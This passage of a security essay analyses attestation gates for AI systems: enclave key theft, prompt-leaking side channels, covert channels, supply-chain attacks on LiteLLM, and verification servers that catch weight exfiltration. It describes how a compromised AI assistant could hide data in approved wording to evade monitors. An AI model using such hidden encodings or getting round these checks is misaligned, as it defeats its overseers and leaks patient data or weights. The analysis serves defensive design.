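Once a key leaks, the pharmacy has to stop accepting it. But a dishonest operator won't report its own theft, and the stolen key's signatures look genuine. So the pharmacy can't revoke the key until someone discovers the attack another way, for example when the pharmacy receives more orders than the approved gate could have sent.

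Intel's mechanism would at least make it easier to recover from a stolen key. After a factory reset of its SGX identity, a machine gets a new identifier and statements about the old one become invalid, so reports forged under the old identity fail. A regulator could require such resets at regular intervals to limit how long an undiscovered stolen key remains useful. But an operator who still had the interposer could steal the new key, so the regulator would also have to control access to the machine.

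Inspections have a similar weakness. An inspector who opens a server could find a DDRop device, because the attack needs it to stay in place. After TEE.fail, the operator can remove the equipment and keep the key, so a later inspection might find an ordinary server. A tamper-evident seal on the case would be more useful than searching for devices, provided the operator can't replace the seal. The regulator would have to apply it before the gate creates any keys, and treat a broken seal as a reason to revoke them.

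Monitoring the machine's speed is less reliable. Earlier DDR5 attacks used equipment that had to slow down the memory bus, which a verifier might have noticed, but DDRop runs at the bus's normal speed.

### Hardware built for a hostile owner

A gate could also run on hardware designed to resist tampering by its owner. Server processors gave up freshness to protect up to a terabyte of memory, but a program that compares a dose with 0.75 needs only a tiny fraction of that. Such a program could run entirely in memory on the chip, with no external bus to attack. Banks already keep important keys in hardware security modules, some of which erase their keys when they detect someone opening the module.

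This works best for exact rules. A guard model that judges medical advice needs far more memory, and probably a GPU, so it would be harder to fit inside such a device. The device must still control the only route to the pharmacy.

Amir (2026), in *AMD is adding tamper-resistant hardware to its chips*, reports that AMD is building protection against physical attack into the back of the silicon. That could make the inside of a chip harder to probe, but it would not by itself prevent TEE.fail or DDRop, because both work on the memory bus outside the processor.

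Flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or FlexHEG, are a more ambitious proposal. Each AI chip would sit beside a secure processor inside a tamper-resistant enclosure. The secure processor would enforce agreed rules on what the AI chip may do, and the parties to the agreement could update those rules later. Unlike an ordinary enclave, FlexHEG is designed on the assumption that the chip's owner may attack it. It requires new hardware, so it could not cover the machines operators already have.

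### Companies under audit and states

International agreements on AI would put hardware isolation under more pressure. *On TEEs for Privacy-Preserving Monitoring in AI Governance* (Gloria Z, 2026) examines whether enclaves could support such agreements. The paper came out of a fellowship at the technical governance team of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that studies risks from advanced AI, and doesn't necessarily represent the institute's views.

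Enclaves are attractive because they could make AI services auditable without mass surveillance. An auditor would check that a data center runs software with the required filters, access controls and logs, without needing to read anyone's conversations. Companies already build similar systems to convince customers that their data is private, so governments could reuse commercial technology.

But under a treaty, the party being audited owns the machines and may be a state or have a state's help. Gloria Z thinks such a party could extract keys from the memory bus relatively easily. A state might also have influence over the chip's manufacturer. Anyone who can certify keys in the manufacturer's name can produce valid attestations for any program without a chip. Gloria Z therefore considers it probably unacceptable to depend only on manufacturers based in one country.

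The operator can also leave the attested VM alone and start a second one without monitoring. The first VM's attestation remains true but doesn't cover the second. This is the problem of complete mediation again, at the scale of a data center. The pharmacy can solve it by accepting orders only from the gate. A treaty auditor has no equivalent, because a model trained in secret doesn't have to pass through anything the auditor controls.

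Gloria Z estimates how much a small gap could matter. In a data center with 10,000 GPUs that each perform 10^15 operations a second, hiding 1 percent of the capacity leaves

0.01 × 10,000 × 10^15 = 10^17 operations per second

At that rate, it takes 10^7 seconds, or about 116 days, to reach 10^24 operations, the strict threshold in the institute's draft treaty. Auditors could look for hidden work by measuring power use and network traffic, recomputing randomly chosen results, or testing whether a GPU holds the model it is supposed to. Gloria Z doesn't think there is a settled design that would account for all the computing.

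The analysis is still fairly optimistic. It treats most attacks on enclaves as problems that engineers can fix with enough testing, and names the lack of auditable hardware as the biggest obstacle. It mainly recommends open chip designs, citing OpenTitan and Caliptra as existing projects. Rival states could inspect the same open design, but they would also need to know that the factory followed it. Publishing a design also doesn't secure its memory bus, so the design would have to include freshness protection for memory.

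*Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026) judges what is available now more harshly. It rates 20 ways to monitor, verify or enforce rules while a model is in use, on a four-point scale from "currently deployable" to "speculative". It then considers how each would hold up against adversaries with three levels of capability in four roles: the developer, the deployer, the user, and someone who fine-tunes or extends the model.

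The technology behind 15 of the 20 mechanisms is already in commercial use, but Ansari stresses that this doesn't make them secure enough for governance. They are ready to be used against people of low or medium capability when the deployer cooperates. None of the 20 is adequate against a highly capable state that deploys the model itself. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards inside the model, although controls outside it can survive. A gate in its own enclave is outside the model, so retraining the model wouldn't remove it, but the state would still own the server the gate runs on.

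These ratings are one researcher's judgments, not the results of attacks. A second rater scored seven of the mechanisms, agreeing on five and rating the other two one step more pessimistically. The evidence on readiness comes from four commercial vendors, so it applies less to models that people run on their own computers.

The physical attacks support Ansari's conclusion about states, and they suggest that attackers with fewer resources than a state can also defeat enclaves. Chuang and colleagues needed less than $1,000 and skills they attribute to computer hobbyists. A company that owns its servers and wants to get around its gate could meet those requirements as easily as a state could.

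## Information that leaks from an intact enclave

An enclave can leak information in three ways even if its encryption holds, its attestation is genuine and nobody has touched the server. Each needs a different defense.

- A side channel leaks by accident. The software in the enclave is honest, but someone outside can infer a secret from its timing or from which parts of memory it uses.
- A covert channel leaks on purpose. A compromised component signals to an accomplice through something the accomplice can measure, such as how busy the memory is.
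- Hidden information can also leave in outputs that the gate approves. A compromised assistant might write "give" to mean 0 and "administer" to mean 1, and the gate would permit both.

### Prompts rebuilt from memory accesses

The host can't read a confidential VM's memory, but it still manages that memory and shares the processor's caches with the VM. In *TDXRay*, Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) used this to reconstruct what users typed into a language model running under Intel TDX. Their attacker controls the hypervisor but has no physical access to the machine.

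The leak comes from the tokenizer, which looks up pieces of the text in a large table. Each piece has its own place in the table, so "vincristine" and "aspirin" cause reads at different addresses. TDX lets the host temporarily block a page of memory for ordinary memory management, and the host then learns when the VM tries to use that page. Timing effects in the cache narrow the location to 64 bytes.

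The team attacked llama.cpp while it ran small versions of Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3 on the main processor. They observed 500 questions once each and scored every reconstruction as

1 − d / L

where d is the number of single-character changes that separate the two texts and L is the length of the longer one. The average was 91.5 percent for Llama and 94.2 percent for Gemma, with 287 and 316 questions recovered perfectly. A high score can still hide a serious error, since "0.15 mg" is 86 percent similar to "0.75 mg". But in a second test, with 500 invented personal profiles, the attack recovered complete credit card details from 79.2 percent of the profiles with Llama and 93.6 percent with Gemma.

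The attacker must know the model's vocabulary, which is usually public, and first send the model thousands of prompts to find the table in memory. This took about six hours for Llama, and the result stays valid until the program restarts. Putting a GPU inside the enclave doesn't prevent the attack because tokenization normally happens on the CPU.

In its notice about the attack, *TDXRay* (2026), Intel calls this kind of observation "architecturally permitted" and leaves the remedy to the software inside the enclave. Hornetz and colleagues note that AMD also excludes page-access monitoring from the attacks SEV-SNP protects against, so a hospital can't avoid the problem by changing vendors.

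Responses can leak in the same way when software turns the model's tokens back into text. *Detokenization Leaks* (2026) demonstrates this on locally hosted systems, including the agent OpenClaw, without any unusual configuration.

### Prompts rebuilt from skipped neurons

Some serving software saves time by skipping neurons, the model's basic computing units, that would contribute little or nothing to the result. Which neurons it skips depends on the text. In *SparSEEty*, Jo, Park and colleagues (2026) attacked PowerInfer, a serving program of this type, running in an Intel TDX confidential VM without a GPU.

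A neuron's weights usually fill at least one 4-kilobyte page, so the host can tell whether the program used a neuron by watching for access to that neuron's page. The host then tries possible tokens, starting with the model's most likely predictions, and accepts the first that would have activated the same neurons. Watching 100 neurons in the first layer was enough to recover both prompts and responses. The reconstructions scored above 0.95 on BLEU, a scale from 0 to 1 that measures how many word sequences two texts share. The monitoring slowed the model by only 3.7 to 7.2 percent, which users might not notice.

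This attacker needs a copy of the base model's weights but doesn't need to send the model any prompts. Keeping a fine-tuned version secret offers little protection, because the attack still worked on one when the host watched 400 neurons instead of 100. The simplest defense is to use software that computes every neuron instead of skipping inactive ones. Two of the five models tested don't naturally have many inactive neurons, so Jo and colleagues had to discard the weakest half of the activations in each layer to make neurons skippable.

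### Timing a neighbor's GPU

An attacker may not need to control the host. In *A Footprint-Sensitive Cross-GPU Timing Channel Through the Shared Host Memory Subsystem*, Song, Cao and colleagues (2026) studied two customers renting separate GPUs in one server. Both GPUs use the server's main memory through the same memory controller. When one GPU writes to many different pages, the other GPU's reads take slightly longer, so an ordinary customer can time its own reads to learn how long a neighbor's model spends generating an answer.

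From this duration the team estimated the length of each answer. The estimates ranked the answers by length almost perfectly, with a correlation of 0.99. The team could also tell whether the model had refused a request, because some models give shorter answers when they refuse. Balanced accuracy, the average of the success rates for refused and accepted requests, reached 0.955, compared with 0.5 for guessing.

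The attack reveals much less than the two on TDX, and it fails more often. It worked from start to finish on only about two thirds of newly started victim programs. It also needs a model that keeps sending data to main memory while generating text. A production setup of vLLM with LMCache, which sends data in bursts, leaked too little to measure. The tests ran the attack across processes, containers and user accounts. Memory encryption would probably not stop the leak, because it doesn't change how busy the memory controller is.

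### Hiding the tokenizer's lookups

Software can close the tokenizer's leak by making its memory accesses independent of the text. *OTRO* (Lee, Wang and colleagues, 2026) does this with oblivious RAM, which makes any two sequences of lookups of the same length look alike from outside.

OTRO keeps the tokenizer's table in a secret random order and copies each entry it reads into a small store. If the tokenizer needs that entry again, OTRO takes the copy from the store and reads an unused dummy entry from the table, so the host sees only reads from random places. Once the store is full, OTRO must reshuffle the whole table, which made the tokenizer 114 times slower when there was only one table. But the table's contents never change, so OTRO keeps several dozen copies in different orders and reshuffles the used ones in the background. It also splits long prompts so that the GPU can process one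 part while the main processor tokenizes the next.

The tests ran on Intel TDX with an H100. For three of the four models, the first token took 1.8 to 2.1 times as long with prompts of 2,000 words, but no longer than usual with prompts of 100,000. The fourth model, Gemma 3 4B, processes prompts so fast that the reshuffling couldn't keep up, and its first token still took 1.4 to 1.9 times as long with prompts of more than 16,000 words. The table copies needed 1.2 to 2.4 gigabytes of extra memory. Throughput, measured with Llama 3.1 8B, stayed within 2 percent of the unprotected system. A hospital assistant that receives short questions would have the largest relative delay, but only a fraction of a second in absolute terms.

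Hornetz and colleagues had tried a simpler protected table and judged the slowdown acceptable because each lookup still took only microseconds. Lee and colleagues found that even a tuned version of that approach made the first token take 3.1 times as long on average.

OTRO doesn't hide the length of the prompt. To measure what length reveals, Lee and colleagues took 20,000 real prompts. Identifying one of them requires

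log2(20,000) ≈ 14.29 bits

The prompt's length in bytes supplies 8.75 of the bits needed to identify it, which leaves 5.54 bits, or about 47 candidates. The number of table lookups would narrow these to about three, so OTRO adds dummy lookups to hide the true number. An attacker rarely has a list that includes the exact prompt, so length alone usually reveals less. OTRO protects only the tokenizer, so the leak from skipped neurons would remain.

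### When a leak weakens the gate

A leak weakens the gate only when it exposes a secret the gate depends on. If a leak reveals to the host that a doctor asked about vincristine, the child loses some privacy, but the gate still denies an order for 1.5 milligrams per square meter.

The most important example is a signing key. An operator who has it can approve its own orders, just as with keys taken from the memory bus. The evidence that side channels on TDX expose such keys is much weaker than the evidence about prompts. Hornetz, Yavarzadeh and colleagues (2026) say on their paper's website that all four of their techniques recovered the secret key in a standard test. In the paper, they report recovering part of the first byte of the key, from an old encryption routine that is off by default. Modern cryptographic code can avoid this leak by using the same memory addresses whatever the key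 is.

Attackers are getting better tools, though. If a host can run a confidential VM one instruction at a time, it can more easily measure small differences in the VM's behavior. Intel added a defense to prevent this, but *TDXploit* describes a way around it that works with more than 99.99 percent accuracy.

Passwords are easier to steal if they appear in a prompt, because they then pass through the tokenizer. Airlock reduces this risk by giving the agent only fake credentials.

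Some rules, unlike the vincristine limit, also have to stay secret. Suppose a hospital uses a guard model to look for staff who order drugs to sell, and keeps the warning signs secret. If those signs are in the guard model's instructions, they pass through the tokenizer too. Someone who read them through the host could tell a dishonest employee how to word an order to avoid detection. Random spot checks have the same weakness if that person can learn in advance which orders the gate will select.

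### Covert channels

In a covert channel, the compromised component can strengthen the signal and repeat it until the accomplice receives it. Song and colleagues also used their GPU timing effect this way. The sender wrote to many memory pages for a 1 and paused for a 0, while the receiver timed its own reads on another GPU. The channel carried 20 bits per second with almost no errors.

At that speed, the damage depends mainly on how large the secret is:

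| Secret | Size | Time at 20 bits per second |
|---|---|---|
| Signing key | 256 bits | 13 seconds |
| Patient's record | 10 kilobytes | 67 minutes |
| Weights of a large model | 1 terabyte | About 12,700 years |

An intruder with 10,000 such channels, each sending a different part of the weights, would still need about 15 months.

A covert channel can leak information, but the pharmacy accepts orders only from the gate, so the dosage limit still holds unless the leaked information is a key. If the gate is supposed to keep patients' records inside the hospital, however, a covert channel bypasses it completely.

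Designers can't remove every covert channel while programs share hardware, and even Airlock leaves some open. Whenever one program's activity affects how quickly another can use a cache, a memory controller or a network card, the two can use the delay to communicate. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because it doesn't hide the activity. Signaling from a compromised agent to a dishonest host is even harder to stop, because the host schedules the VM and manages its memory. The agent could access memory pages in a prearranged order, and the host could observe that order with the same techniques that revealed users' prompts.

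Sharing less hardware closes particular channels. When Song and colleagues moved the two workloads to separate memory controllers, the effect on the receiver's reads fell from hundreds of nanoseconds to less than one nanosecond. They also found that evening out the victim's memory use left a spying neighbor able only to guess. This defense works better against side channels than covert channels, because a compromised sender could switch it off unless something outside its control enforced it.

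A hospital could rent the whole server to avoid sharing it with other customers. The assistant could still signal through the timing of its messages, for example by answering after one second to send a 0 and after two seconds to send a 1. The gate can prevent this by releasing messages at fixed intervals, which delays them.

Since each of these measures requires money or time, a realistic goal is to make the remaining channels slow. A slow channel would take a long time to leak a terabyte of weights but could still leak a 256-bit key quickly, so designers should keep keys out of any component that an attacker might take over.

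### Information hidden in approved outputs

A compromised assistant doesn't need shared hardware if it can hide information in its answers. Suppose that it encodes 8 bits in the wording of each recommendation. The 5,000 agents in Sharma's example make 12 million recommendations a day, so they could leak

8 bits × 12,000,000 = 96,000,000 bits = 12 megabytes per day

Leaking a 10-kilobyte patient record would take 10,000 recommendations, which these agents make in about 72 seconds. At that rate, leaking a terabyte of weights would take 228 years. The accomplice also has to see the recommendations, which is easy with a service anyone can use but harder inside a hospital.

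A gate can reduce the leak by allowing fewer forms of output, since a message with N permitted forms can carry at most log2 N bits. An order containing only a dose from 0.01 to 0.75 in steps of 0.01 has 75 forms and can carry about 6.2 bits. Using steps of 0.05 reduces this to 15 forms and 3.9 bits. Free text has so many possible forms that this approach doesn't help much.

Filters for long strings of digits or unlikely wording catch careless attempts to leak information. But an older result in cryptography, restated in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration*, shows that a sender can in principle hide messages from any practical filter if the text contains enough randomness, as a language model's answers normally do.

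### Re-running answers to look for tampering

The paper's own method, published in 2025, removes most of this randomness. It is meant to protect a company's model weights from an intruder who controls the server that runs the model. Each answer uses a recorded seed, and a separate verification server recomputes a random sample of the logged answers. Recomputing an answer is several times more efficient than generating it, because the model can process a finished answer in a single pass.

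The paper describes the contest between intruder and defender as a game:

1. The intruder receives a random string X of n bits, which stands in for the weights.
2. The intruder writes a response with X hidden in it.
3. A detection rule called the warden examines the response, and the intruder loses if the warden flags it.
4. An accomplice outside reads the response and tries to reconstruct X. The intruder wins if the result is exactly right.

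The accomplice could also guess X blindly, with a probability of 2^(−n). The warden counts as secure if it flags honest responses with a probability of at most α and if, for every intruder with realistic computing power,

P(intruder wins) − 2^(−n) ≤ ε

A good warden keeps both α and ε small. In the basic version of the game, the accomplice knows the seed, which makes the defender's task harder.

The warden can't require identical tokens, because rounding differences remain even with a shared seed. The team ran OpenAI's 4o-mini 1,000 times with the same prompt and seed, and the runs continued with different tokens at about 5 percent of the points they reached. With Llama 3.1 8B on a machine the team controlled, this happened at 0.2 percent of points. An intruder who wants to avoid detection has to hide information within this normal variation.

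For each token, the verification server estimates the likelihood that an honest run with the recorded seed would have produced it. If the likelihood is below a threshold τ, the server also checks whether the token was among the R tokens that the model scored highest. This gives three classes:

| Class | Likelihood | Rank of the token | Most information it can carry |
|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | At least τ | Any | log2 of the number of tokens that would also be safe there |
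| Suspicious | Below τ | Within the top R | log2 R |
| Dangerous | Below τ | Outside the top R | log2 of the vocabulary size |

With R set to 8, a suspicious token can carry at most 3 bits, compared with about 17 for a token chosen freely from Llama 3's vocabulary. The rank check also reduces false alarms, because the likelihood estimate alone gave the worst possible score to about 0.1 percent of honest tokens from Qwen3 30B.

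The team tested four models on 500 prompts, with answers of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3 30B, the rule limited hidden information to less than 0.5 percent of what an unchecked intruder could send, so a theft would take at least 200 times as long. Suppose that a company sends out a terabyte of text a day in 500 million messages of 2 kilobytes. Half a percent of each message is 80 bits, which allows

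80 bits × 500,000,000 = 4 × 10^10 bits = 5 gigabytes per day

Stealing a terabyte of weights would then take 200 days instead of one. A real intruder would probably steal data more slowly than this upper limit allows, although one who found prompts with unusually many honest variations might exceed the measured rate.

The method works because weights are so large. At 80 bits per message, a 256-bit key would need only four messages.

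The paper's abstract puts the false-positive rate for this result below 10^(−2), or 1 percent, but its list of contributions gives 10^(−2) percent, a hundred times lower. In honest answers of 500 tokens, the rule would wrongly flag an average of five tokens per answer at the higher rate and one token per 20 answers at the lower rate. In either case, a company would have to look for patterns across many answers instead of reacting to every flagged token. The paper leaves it to the company's security team to decide how to combine the flags.

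The server can recompute a random sample of messages instead of all of them. If 1 percent of messages contain hidden information, a sample of 460 has a 99 percent chance of including at least one. The checks also reveal ordinary bugs in the serving software.

### Trusting the verification server

The method assumes that the verification server is honest, but an intruder who has taken over one of a company's servers may be able to reach another. The paper suggests running the verification server on separate hardware with simpler code, keeping it almost entirely offline, or using a version of the software from before the break-in. Different teams could also run several verification servers. The paper also suggests putting the server in an enclave, which would bring back the enclave weaknesses described earlier.

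None of this would reassure a regulator that distrusts the company itself, since the company would control both servers. The regulator would have to run the verification server, which would require a copy of the weights.

The defender also has to keep complete logs that nobody can alter and choose a sample that the intruder can't predict. Otherwise the intruder could avoid detection by hiding information only in messages that nobody will check. The seeds need protection too, because an intruder who could choose them could try many and keep one whose correctly computed answer happened to encode the information.

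The paper excludes side channels and covert channels, so an intruder could still send a key to another GPU at 20 bits per second without changing any answer.

Finally, the method detects tampering with the software that runs the model, not with the model itself. If a supplier had trained the hospital's assistant to write "administer" for patients with a certain diagnosis and "give" for everyone else, the verification server would run the same model, get the same words and detect no mismatch.

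## Supply-chain attacks on the gate and its enclave

In a supply-chain attack, someone tampers with a component before the victim installs it as genuine. An attacker can also reach a gate this way, while its supplier is still writing or building it. Attestation can't prevent this because the hardware measures whatever it loads. As Xie and colleagues put it, attestation proves code identity, "not benignity". Suppose an attacker changes the vincristine limit from 0.75 to 1.5 milligrams per square meter before the supplier publishes the gate's measurement. The pharmacy then expects the measurement of the tampered gate, so all its checks succeed and the gate permits the overdose.

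The table follows a hospital's gate from its source code to the keys in the chip.

| Link | What an attacker gains by tampering with it | Who could notice |
|---|---|---|
| Source code | A hostile gate that every honest build reproduces | Anyone who reviews the change |
| Dependencies (outside libraries) | Code inside every gate built with the tampered library | The library's other users, or anyone who compares the package with its source |
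| Build machine | A hostile gate built from clean source, possibly with a valid signature | Anyone who rebuilds the gate and gets a different measurement |
| Finished image | A different program on the hospital's server | The pharmacy, because the measurement doesn't match |
| Published measurement | Acceptance by every verifier that copies the published value | Anyone who rebuilds the gate, or a supplier that monitors what appears in its name |
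| Pharmacy's list of accepted measurements | Acceptance by that pharmacy | The pharmacy's own staff |
| Firmware and microcode | Control underneath the gate, whatever its measurement | The pharmacy, if the attestation shows an outdated version |
| Chip keys | Valid reports for a gate that isn't running | Possibly nobody, until the pharmacy's orders and the gate's records disagree |

Attestation alone protects only the finished image. If someone swaps that image on its way to the hospital, the hash changes and the pharmacy refuses the orders.

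### The LiteLLM attack of March 2026

LiteLLM is an open-source gateway through which programs can call many companies' models. People install it 15 to 20 million times a week, according to the *Incident Report* (2026) from PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages. A gateway like this usually holds an organization's keys to all its model providers, which makes it an attractive target for thieves.

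The attack started with Trivy, a security scanner that many projects run automatically when they build their software. According to the internet company Akamai, a group called TeamPCP used a stolen access token on March 19 to put malicious code behind 76 of the 77 version tags of Trivy's build tool. Projects that used those tags then ran the group's code during their builds, and that code could read their passwords. LiteLLM's developers believe they lost their publishing credentials this way, but BoostSecurity's *TeamPCP Compromises LiteLLM* cautions that nobody has confirmed the exact route.

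On March 24 at 10:39 UTC, the attackers uploaded a malicious version of LiteLLM, 1.82.7, directly to PyPI, and soon afterward they uploaded another, 1.82.8. They bypassed LiteLLM's build process and never touched its source code on GitHub. *Hardening Your LLM Dependency Supply Chain*, a Mozilla.ai post, points out that anyone who checked only the source code would have found nothing wrong.

The malware collected passwords, cloud credentials and other secrets and sent them to a web address that resembled LiteLLM's own. It also installed a backdoor disguised as a "System Telemetry Service", which contacted a server for further instructions, according to an advisory that Schaumann (2026) passed on to a security mailing list in *backdoor in litellm version 1.82.7*. In version 1.82.8, the malware ran whenever any Python program started on the machine, even one that didn't use LiteLLM.

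Researchers at FutureSearch discovered the attack at 11:48 UTC because a bug in the malware crashed their machine, according to the security company Integrity360. The attackers then flooded the public discussion with spam and used stolen maintainer accounts to close it. PyPI received 13 reports from users and quarantined the package.

Sources disagree on how long the malicious versions were available. LiteLLM's *Security Update* (2026) says about 40 minutes, but PyPI counts 2 hours and 32 minutes from upload to quarantine. The downloads fit PyPI's figure better. PyPI counted more than 119,000, which over 152 minutes gives

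119,000 / 152 ≈ 783 downloads per minute

People normally install LiteLLM about 1,700 times a minute, so this would mean nearly half of all installations automatically fetched the newest version. Over 40 minutes, the rate would have been almost 3,000 a minute, well above the usual rate for all versions combined.

LiteLLM replaced its credentials, appointed new maintainers and hired Google's Mandiant team to investigate. It compared its releases from 1.78.0 to 1.82.6 with their source code and found them clean. On March 30 it announced a new version from a rebuilt release system with isolated environments. It also started signing its container images and announced build provenance, a record that lets users verify where a release came from.

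### What the same access would have meant for a gate

The malware stole credentials and did not target a gate, but it could run any code the attackers chose, with the permissions of the program that loaded it. LiteLLM lets operators attach guardrails that check requests and responses, so some of its users run a gate inside the LiteLLM process. Malware in that process could have skipped the gate or changed its verdicts.

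An enclave would not have helped if the malware had arrived before the measurement. Suppose the hospital's supplier had built a new gate that morning with the newest version of LiteLLM. The malware would have become part of the image, and the supplier would have published the image's measurement as genuine. PyPI's quarantine stopped new downloads but could not remove the malware from images suppliers had already built. The pharmacy would have kept accepting the gate's orders until someone noticed the malware and removed the measurement from its list.

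A supplier that builds its gate once a month would have been unlikely to hit the window. For a build at a random time in a 30-day month, the chance is about

2.5 hours / 720 hours ≈ 0.35 percent

A supplier that rebuilds automatically after every change, many times a day, would probably have hit it.

Once inside the gate, the malware could have stolen the key that signs orders. Limiting the gate's connections to the pharmacy and a few other approved addresses would have made the key harder to steal, but the malware could still have permitted overdoses from inside.

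Attackers who wanted to corrupt a gate rather than steal data could change one comparison for a few selected patients, without crashing anything or sending stolen data to a suspicious address. The Mozilla.ai post suggests that even the LiteLLM malware might have gone undetected for days or weeks if it had not contained a bug.

Attestation does help if attackers steal the supplier's publishing credentials and upload a hostile gate, as attackers did with LiteLLM. The hostile gate has a different measurement, so the pharmacy rejects its orders. The hospital can't use the assistant to order the drug until it restores the proper gate, but no child receives an overdose. This protection fails if the stolen credentials also let the attackers publish a new measurement.

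### A malicious release with a valid signature

In October, an attacker compromised LiteLLM again, this time through the official release system. By its own account, LiteLLM "built, signed and published" the malicious version 1.107.0 itself.

Wang (2026), in *The attack chain behind the v1.107.0 LiteLLM release*, traces the attack to a configuration file that somebody put in a public repository in May. The file contained the master key to a system that ran AI agents. LiteLLM removed the file and flagged the key for revocation, but never revoked it. On October 10, the attacker used the key to enter that system and found an access token belonging to the owner of LiteLLM's GitHub organization. The attacker then used the owner's access to run programs in LiteLLM's repositories and steal more credentials, including two engineers' tokens. Zanki (2026), in *New Evidence Shows LiteLLM Secret-Stealing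 Workflows Ran 11 Days Before Supply Chain*, independently found traces of these programs.

The attacker then tried to make the release system fetch its code from a malicious repository. The review process blocked this change, so the attacker used the owner's token to turn off the restrictions. One stolen token started the release and another approved it. Approval normally has to come from an account locked to a physical device in LiteLLM's office, but the company had relaxed this rule the same week to publish updates faster. Wang notes that the owner's token would have let the attacker remove the rule anyway.

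The malicious release stayed on PyPI from about 11:40 to 13:23 UTC on October 21, and the container images for almost another hour.

The safeguards added after March were aimed at a different attack from the one in October. By April, according to PyPI, LiteLLM had adopted Trusted Publishers, which replaces long-lived upload passwords with short-lived ones issued to an approved build system. Stolen developer accounts were still enough to publish a malicious package in October, although the Mozilla.ai post, which promotes a rival gateway, argues that this arrangement prevents that.

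If this had happened to the hospital's supplier, the release system would have built a hostile gate, calculated its measurement and signed both. The pharmacy would have had a correct signature, an approved measurement and a fresh attestation report, but the gate would still have permitted 1.5.

Comparing the source package with the public code could still have exposed the fraud. Singh (2026), in *Compromised LiteLLM 1.107.0 on PyPI Installs a Credential Stealer and Backdoor*, compared them file by file and found a build setting that appeared in no public commit. But the comparison also found four harmless edits that were present in LiteLLM's legitimate releases too. If legitimate releases routinely differ from their source, an automatic comparison raises false alarms and people may learn to ignore it.

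### The list of accepted measurements

An attacker who can't tamper with the gate may still be able to make the pharmacy accept the wrong one through a single false entry on its list of expected gates. The supplier and the hospital might both miss it. Xie and colleagues therefore count the program that checks attestations as part of the trusted computing base.

The list is also hard to maintain. Updating a confidential VM's firmware, bootloader, kernel or startup settings may change the measurement that the pharmacy should expect. According to the security blog Unmitigated Risk, few vendors publish signed reference measurements for their software, so each organization has to assemble its own list. The blog cites a survey in which 84 percent of organizations named checking attestations as their top challenge. A pharmacy that receives unexplained new values every few weeks may start approving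 them without asking why they changed.

### A flaw in AMD's check on microcode

Microcode controls how the processor executes instructions, so the processor can run the gate's code wrongly even when that code and its measurement are correct. The host loads microcode updates, and an AMD processor is supposed to accept only updates that AMD has signed.

In February 2025, Google disclosed a flaw in this check, CVE-2024-56161. A signature covers a short hash of the update instead of the whole update. Unmitigated Risk reports that AMD's check used an insecure hash, which made it possible to load malicious microcode on machines running SEV-SNP. With a weak hash, an attacker can look for a malicious update that satisfies

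H(malicious update) = H(genuine update)

AMD's genuine signature then fits both updates, and the attacker doesn't need AMD's secret key.

For a dosage gate, malicious microcode could in principle make the processor get the comparison with 0.75 wrong, or expose the gate's signing key. Reviewing or rebuilding the gate would not reveal the problem because the gate's code is unchanged.

AMD fixed the flaw with new microcode and, on some platforms, the firmware update mentioned earlier. If a report can't show whether a machine has the fix, the pharmacy has to either reject the machine or trust the operator's claim that the fix is installed.

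### Pinning dependencies

A supplier can avoid most tampered libraries by pinning its dependencies, which means building only with versions it has already chosen. LiteLLM says the March attack did not affect its official container image because the image is built with pinned dependencies.

A pin should include the file's hash as well as its version number. In the Trivy attack, the attackers kept the existing version tags but changed the code they pointed to. Projects that had pinned only a tag still received the malicious code, but checking it against the original code's hash would have revealed the change.

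PyPI also recommends a cooldown, a setting that prevents the installation of packages published in the last few days. PyPI removed both sets of malicious LiteLLM packages within three hours, so a three-day cooldown would have kept them out. It would be less useful against malware that goes undetected for weeks.

Pinning and cooldowns also delay security fixes. A supplier that had pinned an old version of vLLM would still have the flaw in that version's video decoder. PyPI suggests scanning for known flaws and letting security updates skip the cooldown. A gate is usually better off with few dependencies, and one that only compares a dose with a number doesn't need a model gateway.

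### Rebuilding the gate and publishing its measurement

Reproducible builds protect against a compromised build machine, which pinning doesn't. If an outside laboratory compiles the public source and its measurement differs from the published one, either the supplier's build or the published value is wrong. A release like LiteLLM's in October would fail this test, because the public source didn't contain the malicious files.

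Rebuilding detects only tampering that happens after the inputs are fixed. If an attacker has changed the source code, or if a pinned library or the compiler everyone uses is compromised, everyone who rebuilds the gate gets the same malicious program and the same measurement. The October attacker had owner-level access to LiteLLM's repositories and could have tried to hide malicious code in the public source, where a rebuild would not have detected it.

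A supplier could also publish one gate for inspection and give the pharmacy the measurement of another. A public log of measurements addresses this risk. If the pharmacy accepts only measurements in the log, the supplier has to list any hostile version where others can see it. According to Unmitigated Risk, Apple logs every production build of Private Cloud Compute, its system for running AI requests on servers, and users' devices communicate only with servers whose measurements match the log.

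The AEGIS router combines rebuilding with a signed release and a log. Xie and colleagues prove a bound on the chance that an honest verifier accepts a measurement without a signed, logged release that rebuilds to it:

P(wrong acceptance) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(hash collision) + P(false log)

All three terms on the right are negligible if the cryptography is sound. But the bound doesn't cover malicious source code, since a supplier could sign and log a hostile gate that rebuilds exactly from its source. Xie and colleagues rely on human or automated review to catch this, and acknowledge that review can miss things. This is another reason to keep the gate small. They argue that if a whole router ran in the enclave, its code would be too large and change too often for users to check.

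A log is useful only if somebody reads it. LiteLLM has millions of installations, yet PyPI waited 1 hour and 19 minutes for the first report in March. Far fewer people would be checking a gate that a few dozen hospitals use. The pharmacy could give them more time by accepting a new measurement only after it has been in the log for several days, with an exception for urgent fixes that an outside laboratory has rebuilt.

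Openness also helps attackers, who can use AI agents to work out a flaw from a public fix. For this reason, LiteLLM now sends fixes for its most severe flaws to some organizations privately before publishing them. A gate supplier that did the same would have to run code that outsiders couldn't yet rebuild. If it published fixes immediately, hospitals that were slow to update would be exposed to attack.

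### Requiring several signers

The pharmacy could also require several parties to sign each new measurement. Suppose there are three signers and an attacker has a 1 percent chance of taking over each of them in a given year. If these chances are independent, the chance of taking over all three is

0.01 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 0.000001

or one in a million. If one administrator can replace all three signers' keys, the attacker needs only that administrator's account, and the chance may be close to 1 percent again.

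In October, LiteLLM's release system required two people, but the attacker had both their tokens and an owner's account that could override the rule. Signers should therefore belong to different organizations and keep their keys on separate devices. For the hospital's gate, the signers could be the supplier, an outside laboratory and a regulator.

The signers also have to check the gate before they sign. The laboratory could rebuild it and compare the measurement with the published one, while the regulator reviews the source changes. Together, these checks would cover the source, the build machine and the published measurement. They take time, so the signers would need a faster procedure for urgent security fixes.

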